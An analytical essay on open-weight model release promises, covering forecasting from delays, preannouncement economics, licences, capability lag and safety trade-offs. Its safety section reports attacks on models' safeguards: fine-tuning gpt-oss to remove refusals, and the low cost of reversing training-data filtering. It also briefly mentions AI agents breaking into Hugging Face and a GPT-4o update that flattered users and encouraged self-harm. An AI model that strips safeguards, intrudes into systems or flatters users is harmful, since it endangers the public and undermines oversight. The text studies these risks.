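People can also bet on a release. On the prediction market Polymarket, a share in an outcome pays one dollar if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price is a rough estimate of the probability. On 12 July 2025, the day after Altman postponed gpt-oss without giving a new date, a commenter in martinald's Hacker News thread reported that Polymarket's price implied an 81% chance that OpenAI would release an open-weight model before September.

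The commenter bets small amounts against hopeful outcomes as a hobby, and had won about ten dollars the month before, partly because OpenAI "wasn't open". Others in the thread thought a release was less likely than the market's odds implied, and one predicted that nobody would hear of the model again. The timeline in Red Hat (2026) confirms that OpenAI released it in August, which was the more likely outcome at the market's odds. As with FutureSearch, one correct forecast does not show that 81% was the right probability.

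The comment does not give the rules for settling the bet, which could have affected who won. Its link appears to be to a question about an "open-source" model, while the comment uses the term "open weights". Gpt-oss is open-weight, but OpenAI did not publish its training data, so a market that applied the strict definition of open-source AI should have paid those who bet against a release. A market on Grok 3 would have a similar problem if xAI published only Grok 3 mini. Readers need to know which model, licence and date would count before they treat a market's price as the chance of getting a particular download.

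A price also combines two questions, whether the developer will ever release the weights and whether it will do so by the deadline. A trader who was 90% sure that OpenAI would eventually release the weights, and 90% sure that it would do so before September if it ever did, would arrive at 81% (0.9 × 0.9). A trader who was certain of the release but only 81% sure of the timing would arrive at the same price. The two would react very differently if OpenAI still hadn't released the weights by September.

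### What to infer from silence

Call the chance that the weights ever come p. Call F(t) the chance that they would have come by time t, if they come at all. If time t arrives without any weights, Bayes' rule gives the chance that they are still coming:

p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t))

If labs make 100 similar promises and eventually keep 90, p is 0.9. If F(t) is 0.8, labs have kept 72 of those 90 by time t. Of the 28 models whose weights are still unreleased, 18 will be released later and 10 never will, so the chance that any one of them will be released is 18 in 28, or 64%. By the time F(t) reaches 0.95, only 4.5 releases are still to come, against the same 10 that never will, and the chance falls to 31%.

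This calculation is easier in odds. A p of 0.9 means odds of nine to one, and the wait multiplies those odds by 1 − F(t). This table gives the result for other starting values of p.

| Prior chance p | F(t) = 0.5 | F(t) = 0.8 | F(t) = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 54% | 32% | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 83% |

Someone who starts out almost certain of a release can stay confident for a very long time. This is reasonable if the lab has already sent the files to hosting companies, but much less so if the certainty came from an executive's tone.

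The result depends heavily on F, which nobody knows. One way to estimate it is from promises that labs kept. Of nine such releases (Grok-1, Grok 2.5, gpt-oss, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Muse Spark 1.2, Mistral Large 4 and Beam), eight arrived within six months of the promised date. Only Beam took longer, counting from Reflection's first target. That suggests an F of about 0.89 at six months. Grok 3 was about six months late in August 2026, so with a p of 0.9, the chance that its weights were still coming would have been 50%.

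I would not lean hard on that 50%.

 

Most of the nine promises were for releases only days or weeks away, while Musk's was for one six months away, and longer plans probably slip by more. If F were only 0.6, the answer would be 78%. The sample also leaves out overdue promises that labs will still keep, which makes labs look faster than they are.

The formula also assumes that each promise's outcome is fixed from the start. But labs change their minds, and they have more reason to as interest in the model fades each month. A long wait therefore lowers the chance of release more than the table shows. Silence before the promised date is almost no evidence against a release, because F is still close to zero.

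#### How an explanation changes the estimate

A lab's explanation for a delay can change p, the initial estimate of the chance that it will ever release the weights. It can also change F, the chance that the weights would be out by now if the lab is going to release them. If a lab says it needs four more weeks for tests, the expected release date moves later, which lowers F, and those four weeks without weights shouldn't count against a release. But the tests could also fail, which lowers p. Suppose p was 0.9 and F had reached 0.8, for a 64% chance of release. If the explanation brings F down to 0.5, the chance rises to 82%. If it also lowers p to 0.8, the chance is 67%, only slightly above the original 64%.

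"Still training" works in the same way, but it is a valid excuse only until training ends. A new policy of keeping the best models closed lowers p and has little effect on F. Launching a successor can raise or lower p.

A bare confirmation changes a forecast less. When Musk answered "Yes" in February 2026 to a question about Grok 3, it was some evidence that xAI had not dropped the plan, so the estimated probability of release could go up a little, but it was not evidence of when the release would happen. If a lab keeps repeating "later this year", as Reflection did, each repetition deserves less weight than the last, because the earlier ones have already shown that the lab is slow to meet its dates.

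### What waiting costs

Developers usually care more about whether the weights will arrive before a deadline than whether they will ever arrive. Let p be the initial chance that the weights are ever released, and F(t) the chance that they arrive by time t if they are released at all. If they have not arrived by t, the chance that they arrive by a later time u is p(F(u) − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t)). With p at 0.9, and F rising from 0.8 to 0.9 over the next two months, that is 32%, half the 64% chance that they ever arrive. Committing to wait the full two months makes sense only if having the weights is worth at least about three times what the wait costs.

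Companies seldom publish how waiting for promised weights affected them. The documented cases are mostly short and mild. In July 2026, for example, Northflank told customers that it could not deploy Kimi K3 yet. noze told readers that they could try Qwen3.8-Max immediately but could not host it themselves until the weights were released, which happened within ten days.

The cost of a late release depends mainly on what a developer has already committed to. The 32 chips on which Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 together cost $64 an hour, so leaving them idle for a week would cost about $10,750. Customers paying that rate can return the chips, so the real losses fall on those who signed a fixed contract for a particular month.

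Someone who can use the API while waiting for the release may lose very little. Muse Spark 1.2 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. A team that sent it a billion tokens a month and got 200 million back would have paid about $2,100 a month, far less than the price of a rack of chips. A hospital that may not send patient records to Meta did not have that option and went without the product for as long as the release was delayed.

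A team that tested Muse Spark 1.2 through the API in August also had to repeat at least its safety and refusal tests on the published version in October. While it waited, it passed up models it could already download. Mozilla put the best open model in September two points behind Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis scored at 62. That puts the open model at about 60, three points above the model the team was waiting for. A team that needed an American model still had a reason to wait, but most others could have started with the higher-scoring model and switched later if Meta's turned out to suit them.

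## What a release promise does in competition

A promise to release weights can help a lab before it publishes anything, because developers who are waiting for the weights have not yet committed to another lab's model. The promise takes almost no money or effort to make, but to keep it the lab must give away something it could have gone on selling.

### Why companies give weights away

The broadest reason is distribution. A lab that sells access has to sign up each customer and run the servers, but a published model can also spread through hosting companies and other firms' products. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model built by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under a commercial partnership.

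Publishing also attracts outside developers, who write tools and work out fine-tuning recipes that the lab would otherwise have to pay for. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* argues that each installation can draw such work towards the company or country whose model has become the default. Demand for these models has grown quickly. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from the cloud company Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 7% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026.

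Some companies gain from free models because people need other products to run them. Economists call products that are used together complements, and a seller of one benefits when the other gets cheaper. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that downloading weights saves the fixed cost of research, but running the model still costs money for every answer. Alibaba rents out computers that can run models and Nvidia sells the chips, so both can profit from models they give away. According to Gillin, Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for the model host Hugging Face in September 2026.

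A published model also puts pressure on rivals' prices. A hosting company that did not pay to train the model can charge little more than the cost of running it, while a lab with a similar closed model has research costs to recover. Meta was already trying to push prices down before it returned to open weights. In July 2026 it charged $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.1, while three leading closed models cost $25, $30 and $50, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Zuckerberg said other labs had "very high margins". Meta can subsidize its models with advertising revenue, which is not an option for labs that depend on API sales and subscriptions.

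Governments are also an audience for release promises. The US government's AI Action Plan describes open-weight models as valuable for innovation, research and worldwide adoption, and the State of AI Report predicted that a major lab would return to openness to win over the administration. When Meta returned in August 2026, Zuckerberg stressed competition with Chinese rivals in interviews, according to Fortune (2026). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives a more ordinary explanation, that running costs had surged and companies wanted control over their models. Both may have mattered to Meta, since the same release could please officials and customers.

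Companies that release open weights lose revenue and some of their technical lead. Fortune notes that the Llama models gave Meta influence over other companies' AI work, while rivals earned more by selling access to their models.

### The economics of announcing early

Economists use the term "preannouncement" for announcing a product before it is available. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) is the classic analysis. It covers products with network effects, meaning that they become more valuable as more people use them. A product's existing users are its installed base.

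An invented example shows how an announcement can decide such a contest. Suppose 100 developers choose a model family each month, and each values a family at its quality plus one point for every 100 users it already has. Family A is available now and has a quality of 10. Family B has a quality of 12 but will not be out for three months. If nobody knows about B, all 300 developers who choose before its release pick A. When B comes out, A is worth 13 and B only 12, so the next developer also picks A, as does everyone after that.

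Now suppose B's maker announces B after one month, and the next 200 developers wait for it. When B appears, A has 100 users and is worth 11. The 200 who waited adopt B, which is then worth 14, and everyone who comes later chooses B too. Each product's quality is the same in both cases, and only the announcement differs.

Farrell and Saloner conclude that such announcements may leave people better or worse off overall. In the example, the 200 developers who waited got a better product, but the first 100 are left with one that few people will write tools for. The announcement would have shifted the market to B even if B had been slightly worse than A, because the developers who waited would still have given B more users.

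The example assumes that B arrives on time, but software often does not ship soon after it is announced. Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, cite a study by Bayus, Jain and Rao of 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Only about half shipped within three months of the announcement, and more than a fifth took over nine months. The industry calls products announced far in advance "vaporware", whatever the reason for the delay. The company may have run into technical trouble or deliberately announced early to hold off a competitor, and outsiders cannot tell which from the delay alone.

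#### DIVX and the DVD

Dranove and Gandal tested whether an announcement makes buyers wait. DVD players went on sale in the United States in early 1997. On 8 September 1997, the electronics chain Circuit City announced DIVX, a rival system whose discs stayed unlocked for 48 hours before requiring another payment. It gave no firm launch date, and DIVX took about a year to reach the market. Several film studios backed DIVX, so buyers could not be sure which films would come out on which format.

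The study uses monthly sales of DVD players to dealers from April 1997 to June 2000. Sales between September and December 1997 were about 20% lower than would be expected from prices, the season, studio support and the number of hit films out on DVD. The result is only marginally significant. With so few months of data, a gap this large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the announcement had no effect.

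The effect did not last. In January 1998 Circuit City demonstrated a prototype, admitted that the national launch was months away, and began describing DIVX as an extra feature of DVD. Fears of a format war faded. By mid-1999, when Circuit City gave up, there were at least 1.9 million DVD players and at most 165,000 DIVX players. Dranove and Gandal could not tell whether Circuit City had announced early on purpose or had expected to launch sooner.

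#### Why buyers believe announcements

Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, model product announcements as "cheap talk", meaning non-binding statements that are free to make. A company could therefore make a false announcement whenever it helped, but they find that concern for its reputation can still make its announcements partly informative. Mukherjee, in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media*, argues that an established company facing a stronger newcomer may announce a future product to keep its users, but that vigilant customers and media now make vaporware damaging to the company that announces it. The Reddit users who kept asking Musk about Grok 3 are an example of that vigilance.

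Investors seem to discount promises that a company could easily withdraw. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but did not react to others. An API launch is this kind of evidence for a model's quality, but it is weaker evidence that the lab will release the weights, since the lab can still cancel the release.

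A misleading announcement can also hurt the company that makes it, because its own customers may wait. *Vaporware* (2008), an article that weighs this loss against the damage to rivals, concludes that bluffing benefits only a company with a small market share and a new product much better than the existing one. By this reasoning, Reflection AI risked little by promising open models because it had no model on sale in 2025, while OpenAI had many paying customers who might have put off spending when they heard of gpt-oss.

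### Where open weights fit and where they do not

These models apply best to companies that fine-tune. A company that has trained Kimi K3 on its own documents cannot transfer the altered weights to a Meta model, so it has to repeat the work if it switches. If Meta's model is due in three weeks, the company has good reason to wait before it starts fine-tuning. Tools and recipes for a popular model family add to this effect.

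The network effect is much weaker for developers who only send requests to a model and read its answers. They can often change models by editing a line in a settings file, especially if they use OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one interface. A lab gains little by getting them to wait a month, since they could use another model that month and switch afterwards. DVD buyers in 1997, by contrast, had to spend hundreds of dollars on a machine that might become useless.

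The usual models also assume that the announcing company will sell the product. Circuit City hoped to earn money on every DIVX disc, but a lab earns nothing directly from a download. Its gain depends on indirect benefits, such as distribution and demand for its other products, so it gains less from each rival sale it delays.

Rivals can also build on published weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, so a competing company may even welcome the announcement and plan to use the model instead of training its own. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* describes established companies that announce a product to discourage rivals from developing the same one. A promise of free weights might discourage other labs from training an open model of similar size, but it could encourage companies that want to build products with the model. Meta's August promise did not visibly deter anyone. Reflection and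 Mistral published their models in October, and Amazon published Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December. All three had probably invested too much by August to stop.

Unlike in the DIVX story, a promise can also win customers for the lab's own API, because they know that if the lab later raises its prices or closes their accounts, they can move to another host or run the model themselves. A lab gets this benefit as soon as customers believe the promise. Some large customers may instead delay signing up until other hosts offer a lower price.

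### How the incentive changes after launch

Before a model launches, it earns nothing, so a lab that promises to publish it is giving up only potential revenue. Once customers are paying for the model, the lab can see how much revenue it stands to lose by publishing it.

Suppose a lab takes in $10 million a month from a model and keeps half of that after paying for computing. If publishing the weights would send half its customers to other hosts, the lab would lose $2.5 million a month. With ten months left until the next model replaces this one, publishing now would cost $25 million, while publishing in eight months would cost $5 million. Even a lab that made its promise sincerely may find waiting attractive after a successful launch. Economists call it time inconsistency when the plan that looked best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

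Publishing a model therefore costs a lab most soon after a successful launch and less as a successor approaches. If labs made these decisions based on revenue, they would publish a model mainly when they had something better to sell. Two cases look consistent with this. xAI published Grok 2.5 a year after launching Grok 2, and Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after introducing Muse Wonder.

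Meta is an especially useful case because, when it promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it knew that releasing them would cost it revenue. It had charged businesses for access to one of its models for the first time a month earlier, on 9 July 2026, as Quartz (2026) reports. It published the weights two months after the promise, but only once the model was no longer its best.

Moonshot and Mistral fit the prediction less well. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch, when it had no successor on sale and more demand than it could serve. Mistral published Large 4's weights after 23 days, when that was still its newest model. Both companies gave up exclusive access around when it should have been worth most.

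This might have cost the labs less than the example suggests, for three reasons. Moonshot was turning subscribers away, so it lost no revenue when other hosts served customers it could not. Both labs had promised release dates less than a month away, so neither had time to come to depend on the revenue. Other hosts also did not immediately undercut Moonshot. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

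API revenue alone thus does not stop a lab from keeping a promise. It probably matters more when the promised date is far off, as with Grok 3, because the lab has months to get used to the income.

### Publishing the weights and still being paid

Labs can also reduce the cost of publishing weights by requiring some companies to pay to use them. Under the Kimi K3 licence, which Willison quotes, a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

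The licence for Muse Spark Open lets many developers use the model for free. According to Lambert's summary, a company that uses the model in its products needs a separate licence if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. The licence also requires products to display "Built with Muse" and users to accept a list of forbidden uses. The same terms apply to the model's outputs and to altered versions.

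| Licence | Who needs a separate agreement | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Companies that host models for others | $20 million in any 12 months |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies that use the model in products | $20 million a month |
| Mistral Large 4 | Companies that host models for others | None |

The first two thresholds differ by a factor of twelve, though they look alike, and they apply to different companies. A hosting company with revenue of $50 million a year needs Moonshot's agreement for K3 but falls below Meta's threshold of about $240 million a year. A bank with revenue of $1 billion a year can put K3 into its own app without Moonshot's permission, provided neither it nor an affiliate hosts models for others, but it needs a licence from Meta to do the same with Muse Spark Open. Both companies can use Muse Spark Open internally.

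Lambert explains that labs set such thresholds so they can negotiate a share of revenue from companies that resell access. Meta may have had similar arrangements for some time. *Meta agreed to share revenue with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (Adebayo, 2025) reports on a court filing by lawyers suing Meta over its training data. According to the filing, companies hosting Llama had agreed to share revenue with Meta, although anyone could download Llama for free.

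Revenue sharing could also explain why most hosts charged the same for K3 as Moonshot did. A host that owes Moonshot part of each sale has less room to cut its price. But K3 is expensive to run, and first-day prices are weak evidence of how competition will change them. The price of Mistral Large 4 roughly halved around its release, even though every host needs Mistral's permission.

Lambert doubts that the terms are worth the trouble. He writes that almost nobody complies with the requirement to display a model's name, and that many companies will probably ignore the other terms. He calls complicated licences an unnecessary risk for labs that are trying to win back developers. His objection is a strong one, because each restriction protects revenue by limiting distribution, which was a main reason for publishing the weights. Moonshot's terms limit distribution least, since most companies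 that want to use K3 are not in the hosting business.

### Three releases in October 2026

Reflection announced Beam and its test scores on 5 October 2026, and Mistral announced Large 4 the next day. Both labs promised to release the weights later that month. On 15 October, before either had done so, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Lambert calls "a smarter model". Beam's weights followed a day later and Mistral's two weeks after that.

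Reflection and Mistral got some undivided attention by announcing first, and they let customers try their models early. But anyone who waited for either release had a stronger alternative before it arrived. In Farrell and Saloner's terms, the announcements may have kept developers from adopting older models, only for those developers to choose Meta's model instead.

There is no good evidence that Meta chose the date to achieve this. It was already late on its August promise. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a change in Meta's own policy. The other two models also kept some advantages. Beam is smaller and has a permissive licence, and some European customers may prefer a model from a French company.

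Meta's lead was also short. Amazon published the weights of Ergo 47 days after Meta published Muse Spark Open. On 3 December, Ergo was the highest-scoring American open-weight model, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A lab that delays a release by a few weeks in this market can lose much of the time its model would have led.

### How far open weights trail closed models

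The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka measures it on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major release, he counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score.

The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. The average is 107 days, or about three and a half months. Other methods give similar results. According to Mozilla, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of about four months using its own index of capabilities. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months.

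Raschka's figures depend on which releases he counts as major and on what the index tests. They also cover only publicly available models, and labs may have had stronger ones in private. The lag keeps growing until a better open model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind, including the 29 days since its release.

Part of the lag comes from the lab's decision to sell a model before publishing it. Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October, 52 days later, and published the weights on 4 November, after another 12 days:

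52 days to API launch + 12 days API-only = 64 days

The API-only interval therefore made up 12 of the 64 days, about a fifth. For Kimi K3 it was 11 of 95 days, about an eighth. In both cases, most of the lag was the time Moonshot needed to build a model that good, and releasing the weights earlier would not have shortened that time.

This calculation assumes that the API version at launch performed as well as the weights published later. If Moonshot improved K3.1 Pro during those 12 days, the launch version might have matched only an older closed model, and publishing it immediately would have saved less. The assumption would be wrong for Mistral Large 4, which Mistral kept training until the release.

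A long delay leaves the weights further behind competing models. If a model is four months behind when its API opens and the lab publishes the weights six months later, they will be ten months behind by then.

### Whether delays help Chinese labs

American advocates of open weights often warn that every delay gives ground to China. The State of AI Report similarly argues that keeping weights closed may protect a lead in capability but may also leave developers and local users relying on models built elsewhere. Usage figures support the concern. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese labs had built seven of those eight. These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they miss companies that run models on their own machines.

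Lambert, however, reports that in the data Interconnects tracks, Western open-weight models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones with the same performance for their size, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. This suggests that a few months' head start does not lock developers in the way it does in Farrell and Saloner's model. Low switching costs are one likely reason. Some companies may also avoid Chinese models for legal or political reasons and wait for a Western one.

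These two findings are compatible because Lambert compares models of equal performance, and Western labs have seldom offered an open-weight model equal to the best Chinese ones. On 3 December the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the closed frontier, and the best Chinese one was 93 days behind. Chinese models can lead in total use because they are better or more numerous, even if a Western model attracts more users than a Chinese model of equal performance.

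How much a delay matters depends mostly on whether the model is still competitive when it arrives. Mistral's 23-day delay probably made little difference, because no leading Chinese lab published a new flagship in that time. Reflection's delay of about nine months was more serious, because Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2, the model Beam was meant to rival.

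## Safety arguments for delaying, withholding and publishing weights

A lab that publishes its weights late loses part of its lead, but it gains time to find out what people could do with the model. This time matters more for weights than for most software because a lab cannot recall weights once it has published them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published.

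### When waiting pays

Tests justify a delay only if their results could change what the lab does. How long the lab should keep testing depends on the downsides of each extra week of delay, the chance that the week's tests find a serious problem, and the harm the lab would avoid by finding it.

Suppose a hypothetical model is ready to publish. Each week of delay deprives its future users of one unit of benefit. The model has a 5% chance of having a serious flaw, in which case publishing it would do 200 units more harm than withholding it. Each week of testing has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that earlier weeks missed.

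| Week of testing | Chance of finding a flaw that week | Average harm avoided | Cost of the week | Net gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 2.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 1.25 | 1 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 0.63 | 1 | 5.38 |

The lab should publish after three weeks if it has found nothing. There would still be about a 0.65% chance that the model has a flaw, but the expected benefit of waiting a fourth week is smaller than the harm from the delay. Even if the possible harm from a flaw were ten times as great, waiting more than six weeks would not be worthwhile, because the tests find most detectable flaws early. A much longer delay needs another justification, such as a new kind of test or a defence that other people are still building. False alarms shorten the worthwhile wait further, since they keep harmless models from people who would have benefited.

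If the lab sells access to the model through an API, most users can already work with it, so a week without weights harms them less. If that weekly harm falls to a fifth of a unit, five weeks of testing are worthwhile instead of three. The lab can also watch for misuse before it releases the weights, though it can learn little from API traffic about what people could do after training away the model's refusals.

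Most of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the lab, which gives a lab in a hurry a reason to test too little. A lab earning money from exclusive API access has the opposite incentive, because a longer safety review also protects its revenue.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of delaying the release of weights to learn more about misuse. The company published the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was only partly reassuring, because misuse of the smaller versions could not fully show what people would do with the largest. The delay also offered less protection after August, when two researchers at Brown University published their own replication of the full-size model.

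### Marginal risk

Replications like this one weaken the case for withholding. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk that an open release adds to the risk from existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. If an equally capable model is already available to download, an attacker can use that one, and withholding a second protects few people. Suppose that this lowers the harm avoided in the example from 200 units to 40, even though the model itself is no safer. The first week of testing then prevents one unit of harm on average, which only offsets the loss from a week's delay.

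The result depends on which models a release is compared with. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June 2026. K3 still did much worse than leading American closed models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was therefore an advance over other downloadable models, but not over the best models available. The comparison with downloadable models is usually more relevant to misuse, because a closed model's owner can refuse requests, monitor accounts and close them.

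Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use to measure the risk a model adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. The same model can add a great deal of risk relative to the first baseline and almost none relative to the second.

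Critics reply that if labs compare each model with the latest one, every release makes a more dangerous one acceptable. Suppose reviewers ignore any increase in danger below 5%, and each new open-weight model is 3% more dangerous than the last. They would approve every release, and after 24 releases the danger would have doubled. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open-weight release against the developer's previous one. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share of the total risk is still large. It also calls marginal-risk reasoning anti-cooperative, because the developers could instead agree that none of them will build models with unacceptable risks.

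A fixed baseline would keep accepted risk from rising with each release, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that it could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The best fixed limit may also change, since better computer security or checks on orders of synthetic DNA can make the same model less dangerous. A sensible compromise is to use marginal risk to decide whether a particular delay is worthwhile, and an absolute limit to decide what nobody should publish. The absolute limit matters most for a model that leads the field, because no comparable weights are available yet.

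### What labs have tested and removed

#### OpenAI's worst-case study

Labs had often estimated the danger of an open-weight model by measuring how often it refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss. These tests instead assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

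OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests. It compared both versions with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 once, by one point, and otherwise scored lower. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests another open-weight model came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. It scored below o3 in hacking, where many of its failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too early. Extra training on hacking did little to fix these problems or improve its results. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, and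 these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same dangerous training. But the study may have understated what an attacker could achieve, because its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and the researchers did not try to restore the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. They also warned that a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

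Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI judged its model against a "moving target" and without external oversight. METR reviewed the method but could not stop the release. Transformer reports that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's caution could therefore limit only part of the risk from open-weight models.

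#### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot changed the model it was about to publish. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody was trying to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

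The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. To solve a task, the model had to make the target run code the model chose, within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

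Even so, the cuts may have reduced marginal risk. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut K3.1 Pro would have raised the highest score among these open models by about five points, while the released version scored below the previous high. Moonshot also reported that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

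All these figures come from a test that Moonshot built and ran itself, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Moonshot also measured the 81% on the unmodified model. A test like OpenAI's, in which the lab tries to train the skill back in, would give better evidence of how long the reduction will last once the weights are public.

#### Filtering the training data

A safeguard that people can remove in an afternoon offers little protection once weights are published. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a more durable one by preventing a model from learning dangerous material. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents.

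Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subject without hurting their performance on unrelated tasks. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering has several limits:

- **Supplied information.** A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues added a second safeguard against this, but none of their defences withstood further training and supplied information together.
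- **Cost of removal.** Ten thousand steps is a lot for a researcher but cheap for an attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and restoring the lost ability cost about $80 even for the largest.
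- **Uneven results.** OpenAI filtered hazardous biology texts and roughly halved some other biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

The low computing costs are for an attacker who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting it may be the harder part, since the biology, chemistry and hacking datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that filtering made these models resistant at all and attributes the result to how the researchers represented the weights.

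There may be ways to improve on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much further training as a model trained only with filtering. The result is promising, but the model is far smaller than those that labs now publish.

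Hacking is harder to filter out than biology, because the knowledge needed to attack a program is largely the knowledge needed to repair it. That may be why Moonshot's cuts had a modest effect. Few people can afford to retrain a model as large as K3, which offers some protection. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one well-funded group can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

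A lab cannot simply add filtering during a short safety delay, because filtering takes place before or during training. If it discovers a dangerous ability three weeks before the release, it can train the model to refuse more often, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open, but people with the weights can undo that. If the ability itself is the problem, the lab has to repeat part of the training, publish a weaker model or withhold the weights.

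### The case for publishing

Withholding weights also has drawbacks, including for safety. When a lab publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can check its claims about the model. Some research on how models work internally needs the weights, because an API returns only the model's answers. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

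A lab could instead give the weights to selected researchers under contract. This provides much of the benefit of publishing them without giving everyone access, but the lab would choose who scrutinizes its model.

Open weights can also help defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and closed models reportedly refused defenders' requests for help. A model that refuses to discuss attack code can hinder defenders, because they ask about the same things as attackers. Defenders who run their own model can adjust its refusals and keep sensitive evidence on their own machines. Moonshot makes a similar argument for teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

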